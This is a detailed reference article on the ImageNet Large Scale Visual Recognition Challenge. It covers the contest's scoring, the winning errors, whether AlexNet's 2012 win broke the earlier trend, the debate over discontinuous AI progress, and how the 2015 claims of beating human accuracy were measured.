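# The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (2010–2017) as evidence about AI progress

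## How the contest worked and what the winners scored

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, in which computer programs named and located objects in photographs. Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford University organised it with collaborators elsewhere, among them Jia Deng at the University of Michigan and Alex Berg at the University of North Carolina. The training photographs came from ImageNet, a much larger collection that Deng, Li and colleagues had presented in 2009. (The project behind the collection has the same name, and its website carries the contest's rules and results.)

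People cite the contest's scores as evidence that AlexNet, a neural network, broke the earlier trend when it won in 2012, that machines passed human accuracy in 2015, and that small gaps on the leaderboard reflected real differences between programs. All three claims depend on what the scores measure, so this section begins with the rules.

### The images and their labels

ILSVRC took its format from PASCAL VOC, a contest that began in 2005. PASCAL VOC's organisers published a set of labelled images, held a yearly competition on images whose labels they withheld, and ran a workshop where the best teams explained their methods. ILSVRC kept this format but used far more images and classes. PASCAL VOC had 20 object classes and, in 2010, 19,737 images. ILSVRC had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images that year, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and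 colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the first five years.

ImageNet follows WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. By August 2014 ImageNet had about 14.2 million images for 21,841 concepts. For the contest the organisers picked 1,000 concepts, none of which was a kind of another, so "dog" and "beagle" could not both be classes. They chose the first list at random, apart from some hand filtering to remove obscure concepts. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, partly to remove those like "New Zealand beach" that could not be marked with a box in an image. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog, which brought the number of breeds to 120. They did not change the list after that.

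Each year's images were split into three sets. Programs learned from the training set, which had about 1.2 million images (1,281,167 from 2012 on). Teams could check their work on the validation set, which had 50,000 images with public labels. The official score came from the test set, which had 100,000 images (150,000 in 2010) with hidden labels. Teams ran their programs on the test images and sent the predictions to the organisers' test server, a website that compared them with the hidden labels. According to ImageNet, the server now has a limit of two submissions a week.

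To find pictures, the organisers put each class name and its synonyms into several image search engines, in English and in translation. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a definition of the class and a batch of candidate images, and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and harder classes needed more votes. An image of a Burmese cat might need five votes, for example, which is more than an image for the general class "cat" would need. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images themselves, they found 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%, which is a low error rate by most standards. They checked only that the recorded label was true of the image, so other labels could be true of it too, and the scoring rules had to allow for that.

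### Classification and the five guesses

In the classification task, which ran from 2010, a program had to name what a photograph contained. Each image had one recorded label, because marking every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. If a photograph showed a strawberry and an apple but was labelled only "strawberry", the answer "apple" would be accurate but would not match the label, and nothing in the photograph would show which fruit had been labelled. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched.

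Write $C_i$ for the recorded label of image $i$ and $c_{i1},\dots,c_{i5}$ for the guesses, and let $d(c_{ij},C_i)$ be 0 if guess $j$ matches the label and 1 if it does not. The top-5 error over $N$ test images is

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d(c_{ij},C_i).$$

The minimum is the error of the best of the five guesses, so an image adds 1 to the sum only when no guess matches the recorded label. The result is the share of test images with no matching guess.

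Besides solving the strawberry problem, five guesses let a program that cannot tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier list both without penalty. Two entries on the ImageNet results page for 2015 show how much this leniency helps. A team called JHL submitted what looks like the same averaged model twice, once as "top5", with an error of 7.1%, and once as "top1", with an error of 23.9%.

In the early contests the organisers also measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a program's first guess matched the label, and a hierarchical score that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. Russakovsky and colleagues found that all the measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. That is a good reason to use one measure for picking a winner, but a weaker one for judging how well a program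 recognises objects, because measures that produce the same ranking can give very different absolute scores.

### Boxes: localization and detection

Single-object localization, which the organisers tried out in 2011 and made a full task in 2012, was meant to test whether programs had learned to recognise the object itself. A program may be able to name a mosque or a boathouse from the background alone, because these objects tend to appear in distinctive settings. The task used the same images and classes as the classification task, but programs had to give a rectangular box with each of their five guesses. An image counted as correct only if at least one guess had both the right label and a box close enough to a recorded box around one instance of that object.

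"Close enough" means an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. The IoU of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Shifting a box sideways by a third of its width lowers its IoU with the original to 0.5, so the threshold is stricter than it may sound.

The recorded boxes came from crowd workers too. One worker drew a box around one object, a second checked that the box was tight, and a third checked that every instance had a box. The procedure failed on some images, such as those of a bunch of bananas or a carton of apples, and from 2012 the organisers threw out 3.5% of the images for this reason.

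Detection, which began in 2013, required systems to find every instance of 200 classes in an image, including small or half-hidden ones. The classes were mostly everyday ones, so "bird" replaced the many species in the classification list. The labelling was also more complete, because workers established whether each of the 200 classes was present in every validation and test image. Asking 200 separate questions about each of roughly 60,000 images would have taken 80 times the effort of giving 150,000 images one label each, so the organisers asked general questions first. If a worker answered "no" to "is there an animal in the image?", the organisers could rule out every animal class at once.

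Because an image could contain several objects and programs were not limited to five guesses, the score had to penalise both misses and false alarms. For each class, a program returned boxes, each with a confidence score. The scoring procedure went through an image's boxes from most to least confident and matched each to the unmatched recorded box it overlapped most. A box without enough overlap counted as a false alarm, as did a second box around the same object. At any confidence cut-off, recall is the share of the real objects that the program found, and precision is the share of its boxes that were right. Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall reached as the cut-off falls. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that figure over the 200 classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

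Suppose the test images contain two dogs and a program returns three boxes. Its most confident box finds one dog, the next is a false alarm, and the least confident finds the other dog. Precision is 1 when the program has found the first dog and 2/3 when it has found the second, which averages to 0.83. If the false alarm had come last, the score would have been 1, because mistakes lower the score more when the program is more confident in them.

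The 0.5 threshold needed one repair. Take an object of 10×10 pixels and a predicted box of 20×20 pixels that fully contains it. The prediction is off by about 5 pixels on each side, which is roughly how far human annotators miss by. Yet the shared area is 100 and the total area 400, so the IoU is 0.25 and the box fails. PASCAL VOC handled such objects by marking them as difficult and ignoring them. ILSVRC had classes like "nail" and "ping-pong ball", where ignoring small objects would have left little to score, so for a recorded box $B$ of width $w$ and height $h$ the organisers set the threshold at

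$$\text{thr}(B)=\min\left(0.5,\ \frac{wh}{(w+10)(h+10)}\right).$$

For the 10×10 object, this gives 100/400 = 0.25, so the 20×20 box just passes. For a 25×25 object, the fraction is 625/1,225, or 0.51, so the ordinary threshold applies. The change affected 5.5% of the objects in the validation set.

In 2015 the organisers added detection from video, with 30 classes labelled throughout each clip. The winning score rose from 68 mAP that year to 82 in 2017.

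### The winning errors in classification

Entries on provided data used only the contest's own images for training, while entries on outside data used others as well. Through 2013 only entries on provided data counted officially; from 2014 the contest ranked the two separately. AlexNet's team, which entered as SuperVision, scored 16.4% on provided data and 15.3% with extra ImageNet pictures, and people cite both numbers as the 2012 result. The table includes only provided-data entries.

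| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with the University of Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox Research Centre Europe) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | MSRA (Microsoft Research) | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen (a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security) | 2.99% |
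| 2017 | WMW (Momenta and the University of Oxford) | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the rest come from the organisers' yearly results pages. The classes and test images stayed the same from 2012 to 2017, so those six rows are directly comparable. The first two rows are less comparable because the organisers changed a third of the classes between 2010 and 2011. Russakovsky and colleagues still compare them with later years because the scale was the same, which seems fair for a drop from 28% to 7% but less so for a difference of two or three points.

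The winning error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012 (9.4), but the largest drop relative to the previous year's rate was in 2015, at about 46%, compared with about 43% in 2014 and 36% in 2012.

The winners of 2010 and 2011 computed features that people had designed, such as summaries of local edges, and trained a fairly simple classifier on top. From 2012 every winner used convolutional networks, neural networks that apply the same small learned filters across the whole image, layer after layer. Three of the later winners changed the design of such networks in ways that lasted:

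- GoogLeNet, in 2014, ran filters of several sizes side by side within each of its modules and compressed the data in between, so that a network of 22 layers could be both deeper and wider without a matching rise in computation.
- ResNet, Microsoft's network of 2015, carried the input of each block of layers around the block and added it to the output, so that the block had only to learn a correction; this let the team train networks of up to 152 layers, at depths where plain stacks of layers had begun to do worse.
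- SENet, the basis of WMW's entry in 2017, averaged each filter's output over the whole image and used those averages to strengthen some filters and weaken others.

Trimps-Soushen won in 2016 with a best classification error of 2.991%. ImageNet lists that entry simply as an ensemble, which means the team combined the outputs of several networks. The winning entries of 2015 and 2017 were also ensembles, so no single network achieved these errors. In 2015 Microsoft beat second-placed ReCeption by 3.567% to 3.581%, a difference of only 14 images in 100,000. The gap was wider in 2017. According to the ImageNet results page, WMW had an error of 2.251% and Trimps-Soushen 2.481%, a difference of 230 images.

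Localization improved along with classification. Among entries trained only on the provided data, the winning error fell from 42.5% in 2011, when only two teams took part, to 34.2% in 2012 and 25.3% in 2014. It fell to 9.0% in 2015, again through Microsoft's entry, and to 6.2% in 2017.

### Detection scores and the effect of more data

From 2013 to 2014, the best detection score on provided data rose 14.6 points, from 22.6 mAP by the University of Amsterdam's team (UvA) to 37.2 by the National University of Singapore. The best score with outside data rose 23.0 points, from 20.9 to GoogLeNet's 43.9. The ImageNet results page for 2014 lists GoogLeNet under additional training data because the team had first trained its networks on the classification images. The near doubling that people usually quote, from 22.6 to 43.9, therefore compares scores from different rankings. Even the gain on provided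 data came partly from a larger training set, since the organisers had added 60,658 fully labelled images in 2014.

Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of data from that of better methods. They looked for cases where the same program had run with and without each addition, always on the same test set:

- With the 2014 detection images in place of the 2013 ones, UvA's program of 2013 rose from 22.6 to 26.3, and R-CNN, a detector from Berkeley, from 31.4 to 34.5.
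- With the classification images on top, a program from NEC rose from 19.6 to 20.9 in 2013, and UvA's newer program from 32.0 to 35.4 in 2014.

Each addition therefore raised the score by between 1 and 4 points. UvA's change of method between the two years, with the training data held fixed, raised it by almost 6. The organisers concluded that the 21-point rise between the winning entries came mainly from algorithms. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, since even the larger gains from the two additions, 3.7 and 3.4 points, total about 7, a third of the rise. But the evidence comes from four comparisons on four programs, none of them GoogLeNet. Nobody reran the winning entry without its extra images, and a bigger network might have gained more from them than UvA's did. "Algorithms" here also covers anything else that changed, including how much computation a team could use.

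The winning scores on provided data after that were 62.1 in 2015 (Microsoft), 66.3 in 2016 (CUImage) and 73.1 in 2017 (BDAT, a team from Nanjing and Imperial College London). Comparing these with the 37.2 of 2014 requires a caveat, because the meaning of "provided" changed. In the detection task, ImageNet (2014) counted features learned from the classification images as external data, but ImageNet (2016) defined provided data as images and labels from any of the contest's tasks. The 2015 results seem inconsistent, since both rankings include entries that had learned from the classification images. GoogLeNet's 43.9 would probably have counted as provided data under the later definition. At the final workshop, Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed a chart in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* that listed 23, 44, 62, 66 and 73 in a row. The later definition makes that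 chart more defensible than it looks, though its first step, from 23 to 44, still compares scores based on different kinds of training data.

Two smaller issues also make the detection scores harder to compare across years. The organisers replaced part of the test set in 2016 and again in 2017, when they added 5,500 new images, so later scores were measured on partly different images. The official winner was also always the team that came first in the most object classes, rather than the team with the highest mAP. The two criteria agreed every year through 2014, but in 2017 they ranked two teams below first place differently. DeepView won 10 classes with 59.3 mAP, while NUS-Qihoo won 9 with 65.7. BDAT led on both criteria.

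### The end of the contest

Interest grew for most of the contest's life. Park and colleagues count 35 entries in 2010, 15 in 2011, 29 in 2012, 81 in 2013, 123 in 2014, 157 in 2015, 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017. One team could submit several entries, and the 123 in 2014 came from 36 teams.

The last workshop took place on 26 July 2017 at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. ImageNet (2017) announced it as marking "the last of the ImageNet Challenge competitions", with a focus on unanswered questions and future directions, from "cognitive vision" to robots. The organisers gave no explicit reason for stopping, either in that announcement or in the notice that handed the contest over. One possible reason, suggested by the scores, is that better programs had little room left to show improvement. By 2017 all five of the winning program's guesses were wrong on about 2,250 of the 100,000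 test images, and if the organisers' spot check was representative, some 300 test images had wrong labels. As early as 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues had named outlining objects pixel by pixel as the next challenge and pointed to another dataset, COCO, that already addressed that task. At the workshop, *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) listed collections that others had built on ImageNet's example, including SpaceNet, MusicNet and Medical ImageNet.

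ImageNet (2017) reported that, on the day of the workshop, the organisers passed all three remaining tasks (localization with classification, detection, and detection from video) to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The test server stayed open for classification. The organisers updated the classification test set in October 2019, so later scores may not be strictly comparable with those in the table.

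## AlexNet's 2012 win and whether it broke the trend

Whether AlexNet's win broke the trend depends on how its top-5 error of 16.4% compares with the very short trend before 2012 and with the pace of improvement afterwards.

### What AlexNet did differently

The 2010 and 2011 winners used hand-designed features and processed each image in stages. The first stage described small patches of the image, for instance with SIFT, which records the directions of the edges in a patch. The second condensed those descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole image. XRCE's 2011 program did this with Fisher vectors, which record how an image's patches differ from those of a typical image. The last stage, the only one that learned from the labels, was a linear classifier. It gave each number a weight for each class, added up the weighted numbers and picked the classes with the highest totals.

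AlexNet replaced all of this with one network that learned from the raw colour values of the pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. It had 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, the weights that training adjusts.

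Convolutional networks existed before 2012, but training one of this size was hard because it took a lot of computation and a network with so many parameters tends to memorise its training images. To speed up training, the team used rectified linear units, which output $\max(0,x)$ for an input $x$. The usual alternative, $\tanh(x)$, flattens out for large inputs, which slows learning. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, a four-layer network with rectified linear units reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh units.

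The team also split the network across two graphics processors with 3 gigabytes of memory each, because it did not fit on one. Each processor held half of the filters, and the two exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

The team used dropout in AlexNet's first two fully connected layers to reduce memorisation. It set each unit's output to zero with probability 0.5 every time the network processed a training image, so that no unit could depend on particular others being active. The team also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, though the copies were very similar to one another.

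Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much some of their choices helped:

| Change | Fall in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | 1.8 |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | 1.3 |
| Doubling the filters per convolutional layer, using two processors | 1.2 |
| Damping a unit's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.2 |
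| Letting the regions that the network summarises overlap | 0.3 |

These add up to 5.8 points. The effects may not be additive, and the team measured them on more than one set of images, but a network with none of the five might have had an error of about 22%. That would still have beaten every other entry in 2012. Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from training a large, deep network on over a million labelled images. Depth mattered too, since removing any of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 points. The paper gives no comparable error figures for rectified linear units or dropout, but the team could not have experimented with networks this large without rectified linear units, and the network overfitted badly without dropout.

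### The two figures for 2012

AlexNet's 16.4% error rate came from averaging five networks trained only on the provided data. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, scored 26.2% with Fisher vectors. Krizhevsky and colleagues got 15.3% by adding two more networks, which they had first trained on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011. The abstract of their paper compares 15.3% with 26.2%, a gap of 10.9 points, but the gap is 9.8 points when both entries use only the provided data.

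Either gap is far too large to have come from a lucky choice of test images. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much each entry's error rate would vary with that choice by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test images and rescoring the entry. Their 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.04–16.80% for AlexNet and 25.71–26.65% for ISI. AlexNet also won the localization task, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for the next team, even though the organisers considered its method of placing boxes weaker than its rivals'.

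### Measuring the jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project that looks for evidence about the future of AI, checked whether the result was a discontinuity, meaning a jump above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. It divides the new progress by the earlier yearly progress and subtracts the time that actually passed. For a contest held once a year, with $e$ for the winning error and $f$ for the scale on which one measures it, the size of the jump is

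$$\text{jump}=\frac{f(e_{2012})-f(e_{2011})}{f(e_{2011})-f(e_{2010})}-1.$$

Measured by raw error, the winning score improved by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 (28.2% to 25.8%) and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the 2012 improvement would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, which put the 2012 result 2.9 years ahead of the earlier trend.

Raw error may be a poor measure of progress, since going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore also uses the logarithm of the error, on which every halving counts the same, and the reciprocal of the error, on which each halving counts for more than the last. AlexNet's gain was worth about 3 years of progress at the earlier rate on raw error, 4 on the logarithm and 6 on the reciprocal. All three are below AI Impacts' 10-year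 threshold for reporting a discontinuity.

### How far to trust the calculation

The arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence that nothing unusual happened. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points to define a trend, and ILSVRC had only two before AlexNet. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve up to that point "entirely ambiguous". The table shows how the result changes when those two points are altered. These calculations are this reference's own, not AI Impacts'.

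| Assumption | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual winning errors | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 2010 winner at 26.8% instead of 28.2% | 8.4 years | 10.9 years | 14.4 years |
| NEC absent in 2010, so XRCE wins with 33.6% | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |
| All programs on the 2010 test set | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |

If NEC, the 2010 winner, had achieved an error rate 1.4 percentage points lower, AlexNet would have counted as a discontinuity on two of the three scales. If NEC had not entered, AlexNet would have been close to the trend, because XRCE, the 2010 runner-up, won in 2011 with an error rate almost 8 points lower than its 2010 result. The trend is weak because it depends so much on which teams entered, and only four did in 2011.

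The organisers changed some of the classes before both the 2011 and the 2012 contests, so the three winning errors come from somewhat different tests. To avoid this problem, the last row uses results that Krizhevsky and colleagues reported on the unchanged 2010 test set: 28.2% for that year's winner, 25.7% for the best result published since, and 17.0% for a single AlexNet. If these results are treated as a year apart, like the contests, the jump is slightly smaller than with the official scores, so the change of classes did not create it. However, the labels of the 2010 test set were public by then, and the team did most of its experiments on that version, so its choices may have suited those images.

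The 10-year threshold is also very demanding for a contest this young. On the raw scale, with progress of 2.4 percentage points a year, even a program with no errors would have been a jump of only 9.75 years, so no result in 2012 could have met the threshold. AlexNet would have needed an error rate of 9.7% to meet it on a logarithmic scale, or 13.3% on a reciprocal scale.

There is also some evidence that the older methods had stalled. Without AlexNet, the winning error in 2012 would have been 26.2%, slightly worse than in 2011. XRCE, competing again with a partner from the French institute INRIA, went from 25.8% to 27.1%. The new dog breeds may have made the task harder. Either way, extending the 2010–2011 trend to 2012 probably overstates what hand-designed features would have achieved that year, and so understates how far ahead AlexNet was.

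### A jump or a change of pace

AI Impacts calculated only whether there was a one-off jump in progress, not whether the pace changed lastingly. After a one-off jump, progress would have returned to its old rate. The winning error fell by 9% in 2011. At that rate, it would have fallen from 16.4% in 2012 to 12.6% in 2015, but it actually fell to 3.57%.

AlexNet cut the winning top-5 classification error rate by 36% in 2012. The rate then fell by 29%, 43% and 46% in the next three contests, or about 40% a year on average, so AlexNet's improvement was typical of that period. The falls were smaller in 2016 (16%) and 2017 (25%), but still well above the 9% fall in 2011.

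This makes 2012 look like the first year of a faster trend. The pace after 2012 is measured from five yearly results on the same classes and test images, which are much better evidence than the two earlier scores. The pace before 2012 remains uncertain because the 9% reduction covers only one year, and XRCE cut its own error by 23% in that year. But even 23% is well below the 40% that followed.

Other teams adopted the new method quickly. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and that nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error on provided data that year. In 2013, 24 teams competed, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. Some of the faster progress must therefore have come from more people working on the problem, although many presumably joined because AlexNet had shown that the approach worked.

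AlexNet's creators describe 2012 as a break. In the prologue to a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that their own entry "triggered an overdue paradigm shift" and "almost halved the error rate". The second claim is generous, since AlexNet's error was 37% below the runner-up's with the provided data and 42% below with outside data. But they also trace the method to networks of the 1980s, which lacked enough labelled data and computation, and they call the ImageNet collection "the essential missing ingredient".

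### The dispute over sudden progress

AI Impacts studied AlexNet as part of a larger question: whether AI is likely to reach human-level abilities through a sudden leap or through steady improvement. Its wider study, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in 2020, found ten events in the history of technology that clearly added more than a century of progress at once, and 53 smaller or less clear-cut jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that no argument it has seen justifies expecting a large discontinuity in AI beyond the very low base rate for all technologies, though it treats the question as open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities.)

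The base rate of abrupt progress is hard to estimate from these cases. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and examined those for which it could find data, so the sample heavily favours jumps. AlexNet came from that list and still fell short of the threshold, which is some evidence against calling it an extraordinary leap, though the problems with the threshold described above apply here too.

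Carl Shulman, a researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, accepts that AlexNet was an unusual case. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he describes the move of neural networks to graphics processors as an especially favourable period for technical development. He argues that milestones are more likely than usual to fall in such periods, but that most still fall outside them. He doesn't expect a massive algorithmic leap to coincide with AGI, partly because AI has passed human competence in many fields over the course of decades.

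Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks sudden progress is much more likely, answered that whether such a powerful algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world. If he is right, a record of mostly gradual milestones is weak evidence about whether researchers will find one. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he made a more concrete argument using AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go. By his account, AlphaGo contained little that was new relative to earlier AI yet broke the trend in Go performance, so results can jump even when the underlying technology develops gradually.

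AlexNet fits that description fairly well, though Yudkowsky was not discussing it there. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledged that their design resembled an earlier network by Dan Cireşan and colleagues, which also ran on graphics processors and won four image competitions between May 2011 and September 2012. But those wins can also support the gradual view. Convolutional networks were already beating other methods elsewhere, so part of the jump in ILSVRC may reflect how late they arrived at that contest. Someone who followed Cireşan's results as well as the ILSVRC scores would have had some warning of the 2012 jump.

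*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, another reply to AI Impacts, collects remarks from Yudkowsky's side of the debate. It suggests that the real disagreement is over the source of most improvement in early AGI, not over jumps. That improvement could come from existing systems that keep getting better or from new kinds of system that improve at a steeper rate. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. She sees no reason why a steeper rate of improvement would matter if it does not produce that.

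ILSVRC shows why it might. Measured her way, AlexNet was a jump of a few years. But anyone who had used the pre-2012 trend to predict the winning error of 2015 would have been wrong by a factor of about five, even on the logarithmic scale, mostly because the pace changed. Even at the faster pace, the error still took three years to fall from 16.4% to 3.57%, and the results were public each year. That is quick for a field of research, but much slower than the overnight leap that worries Yudkowsky.

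### AlexNet as a yardstick for algorithms

Forecasters also use AlexNet as a baseline for measuring later progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained newer networks until each matched AlexNet's 2012 accuracy, and counted the arithmetic operations this took. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 needed about 1/44 as many operations as AlexNet had, which means the required computation halved roughly every 16 months. Doubling every two years, a common rule of thumb for hardware, would have given an improvement of about 11 times over the same seven years.

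The method separates gains due to better algorithms from gains due to more computing power, which the contest's scores cannot do. But the trend line is based on six data points, and holding accuracy at the 2012 level leaves out improvements that help only in larger or more accurate networks. The trend line also starts with AlexNet, so it cannot show whether algorithms had improved more slowly before then.

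In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the separate effects of computation, data and algorithms by fitting a statistical model to published results on the contest's classification images rather than retraining networks. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls within that interval, but the interval is so wide that this is weak confirmation. Over ten years, halving every 25 months cuts the computation needed by a factor of 28, while halving every 4 months cuts it by a factor of about a billion.

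Small differences in the assumed rate greatly change long-range forecasts. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an essay on AI forecasting, applied the 16-month figure from image classification to machine learning in general. That gave about 160 times greater efficiency by the end of the decade, which the essay widened to a range of 100 to 1,000 times by 2030. Its author later added a note expressing less confidence about algorithmic progress.

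## Whether machines passed human accuracy

The claim that machines passed human accuracy in 2015 is based on a comparison with one man, who labelled 1,500 test images in 2014 with a top-5 error of 5.1%.

### The human test

Andrej Karpathy shared an office with the contest's organisers at Stanford and wanted to know how people would compare with GoogLeNet, which had just won with an error of 6.7%. He built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 classes, each with 13 example images from the training set. The list grouped similar classes together, and users could search it by text. For each image, users picked five classes, as the competing programs did.

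It was hard to find people who could label the images accurately. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, recalls that he first considered using Mechanical Turk workers or paid undergraduates, then organised a labelling session for experts in his own lab. Even after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 classes, people kept missing the right one, with error rates as high as 13–15%. He eventually labelled the images himself, and writes that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet".

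Russakovsky and colleagues, the challenge's organisers, compared GoogLeNet with two human annotators. The first, A1, practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, though some dog breeds took several minutes. The second, A2, practised on 100 images and labelled 258. They report that A1 had an error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A2 had an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on those 258. Practice probably explains much of the difference between the two people, but one person at each level of practice is too few to be sure.

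A1's lead over GoogLeNet was probably real. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that if the two were equally accurate, a lead this large would arise by chance 2.2% of the time. Their test treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different images, but both came from the same ones. A1 was right on 72 images that GoogLeNet missed, and GoogLeNet was right on 46 that A1 missed. Comparing the answers image by image gives a probability of about 1%, so the evidence for A1's lead is somewhat stronger than Russakovsky and colleagues reported.

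A1 and A2 both labelled 204 of the images, and both were wrong on only five (2.4%). GoogLeNet's error rate on the same 204 images was 4.9%. Russakovsky and colleagues took this as a hint that a group of people could beat a single person. The comparison favours the people, though, because two annotators have up to ten guesses between them, while a real team would have to agree on five.

### Different kinds of mistake

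The organisers went through the errors on A1's 1,500 images and estimated how many had each cause. The table leaves out a few rarer causes.

| Cause of the error | GoogLeNet (102 errors) | A1 (76 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects, with no sign of which one counts | 24 | 12 |
| Object very small or thin | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract depiction, such as a sketch or a plush toy | 6 | 0 |
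| Similar classes, such as breeds of dog | 7 | 28 |
| Annotator unaware that the class was on the list | – | 18 |
| Too few example images of the class | – | 4 |

GoogLeNet missed things that people find easy, such as the sunglasses on a standing person or an ant on a stem. People can use context to infer that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill. A1's errors came mostly from not knowing the classes well enough. An annotator might reject "Kelpie" for a brown dog because all 13 examples happen to be black. The last three rows account for 50 of A1's 76 errors, so A1's 5.1% error rate depends heavily on how well one person had learned 1,000 class names and 120 dog breeds.

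More study would presumably have lowered A1's error. If he had been right on the 18 images where he didn't think of the class, it would have been 3.9%. In a February 2015 update, Karpathy wrote that human accuracy "is not a point", because it depends on how much effort and expertise people bring. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get the error down to 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit. He extrapolated these numbers from his own mistakes and did not test them.

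### Microsoft's 4.94% and ResNet's 3.57%

In February 2015 a team at Microsoft Research reported an error of 4.94% on the full test set, the first published result below A1's 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes two changes to earlier networks. AlexNet's rectified linear units output zero for every negative input, whereas the new units multiplied negative inputs by a small number that the network learned. The team also chose the starting weights so that signals would not shrink or grow too much as they passed through many layers. It trained only on the provided data and averaged the predictions of six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation set, so the team needed the averaging to get below A1's error.

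The paper is subtitled "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", but in the text Kaiming He and colleagues warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They wrote that on everyday classes, like those of PASCAL VOC, machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people. Their own program's accuracy also varied widely between classes. It made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 classes, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

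Even as a comparison with A1, the 4.94% settles nothing. A1 made 76 errors on 1,500 images, an error of 5.07%, and the standard error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0507\times 0.9493}{1500}}\approx 0.0057.$$

The 95% confidence interval for A1's error is roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, or about two standard errors either way. The gap between 5.1% and 4.94% is only 0.16 percentage points. With two fewer mistakes, A1 would have had an error of 4.93%, and the headline would have been false. The interval also accounts only for chance in which images A1 was given, not for the choice of person. A2's 12.0% error suggests that the choice of person matters more.

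ResNet's 3.57%, later in 2015, is much better evidence because it lies below the whole interval. If A1's true error had been 3.57%, he would have made about 54 mistakes on average in his 1,500 images, and the chance of making 76 or more would have been well under 1%. By the end of 2015, a program had clearly beaten A1 on the contest's own score. Karpathy thought a team of experts might reach 3%, and the winning error fell just below that in 2016.

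### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that AI took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Reaching the untrained level had taken more than 14 years, counting from an early convolutional network of 1998.

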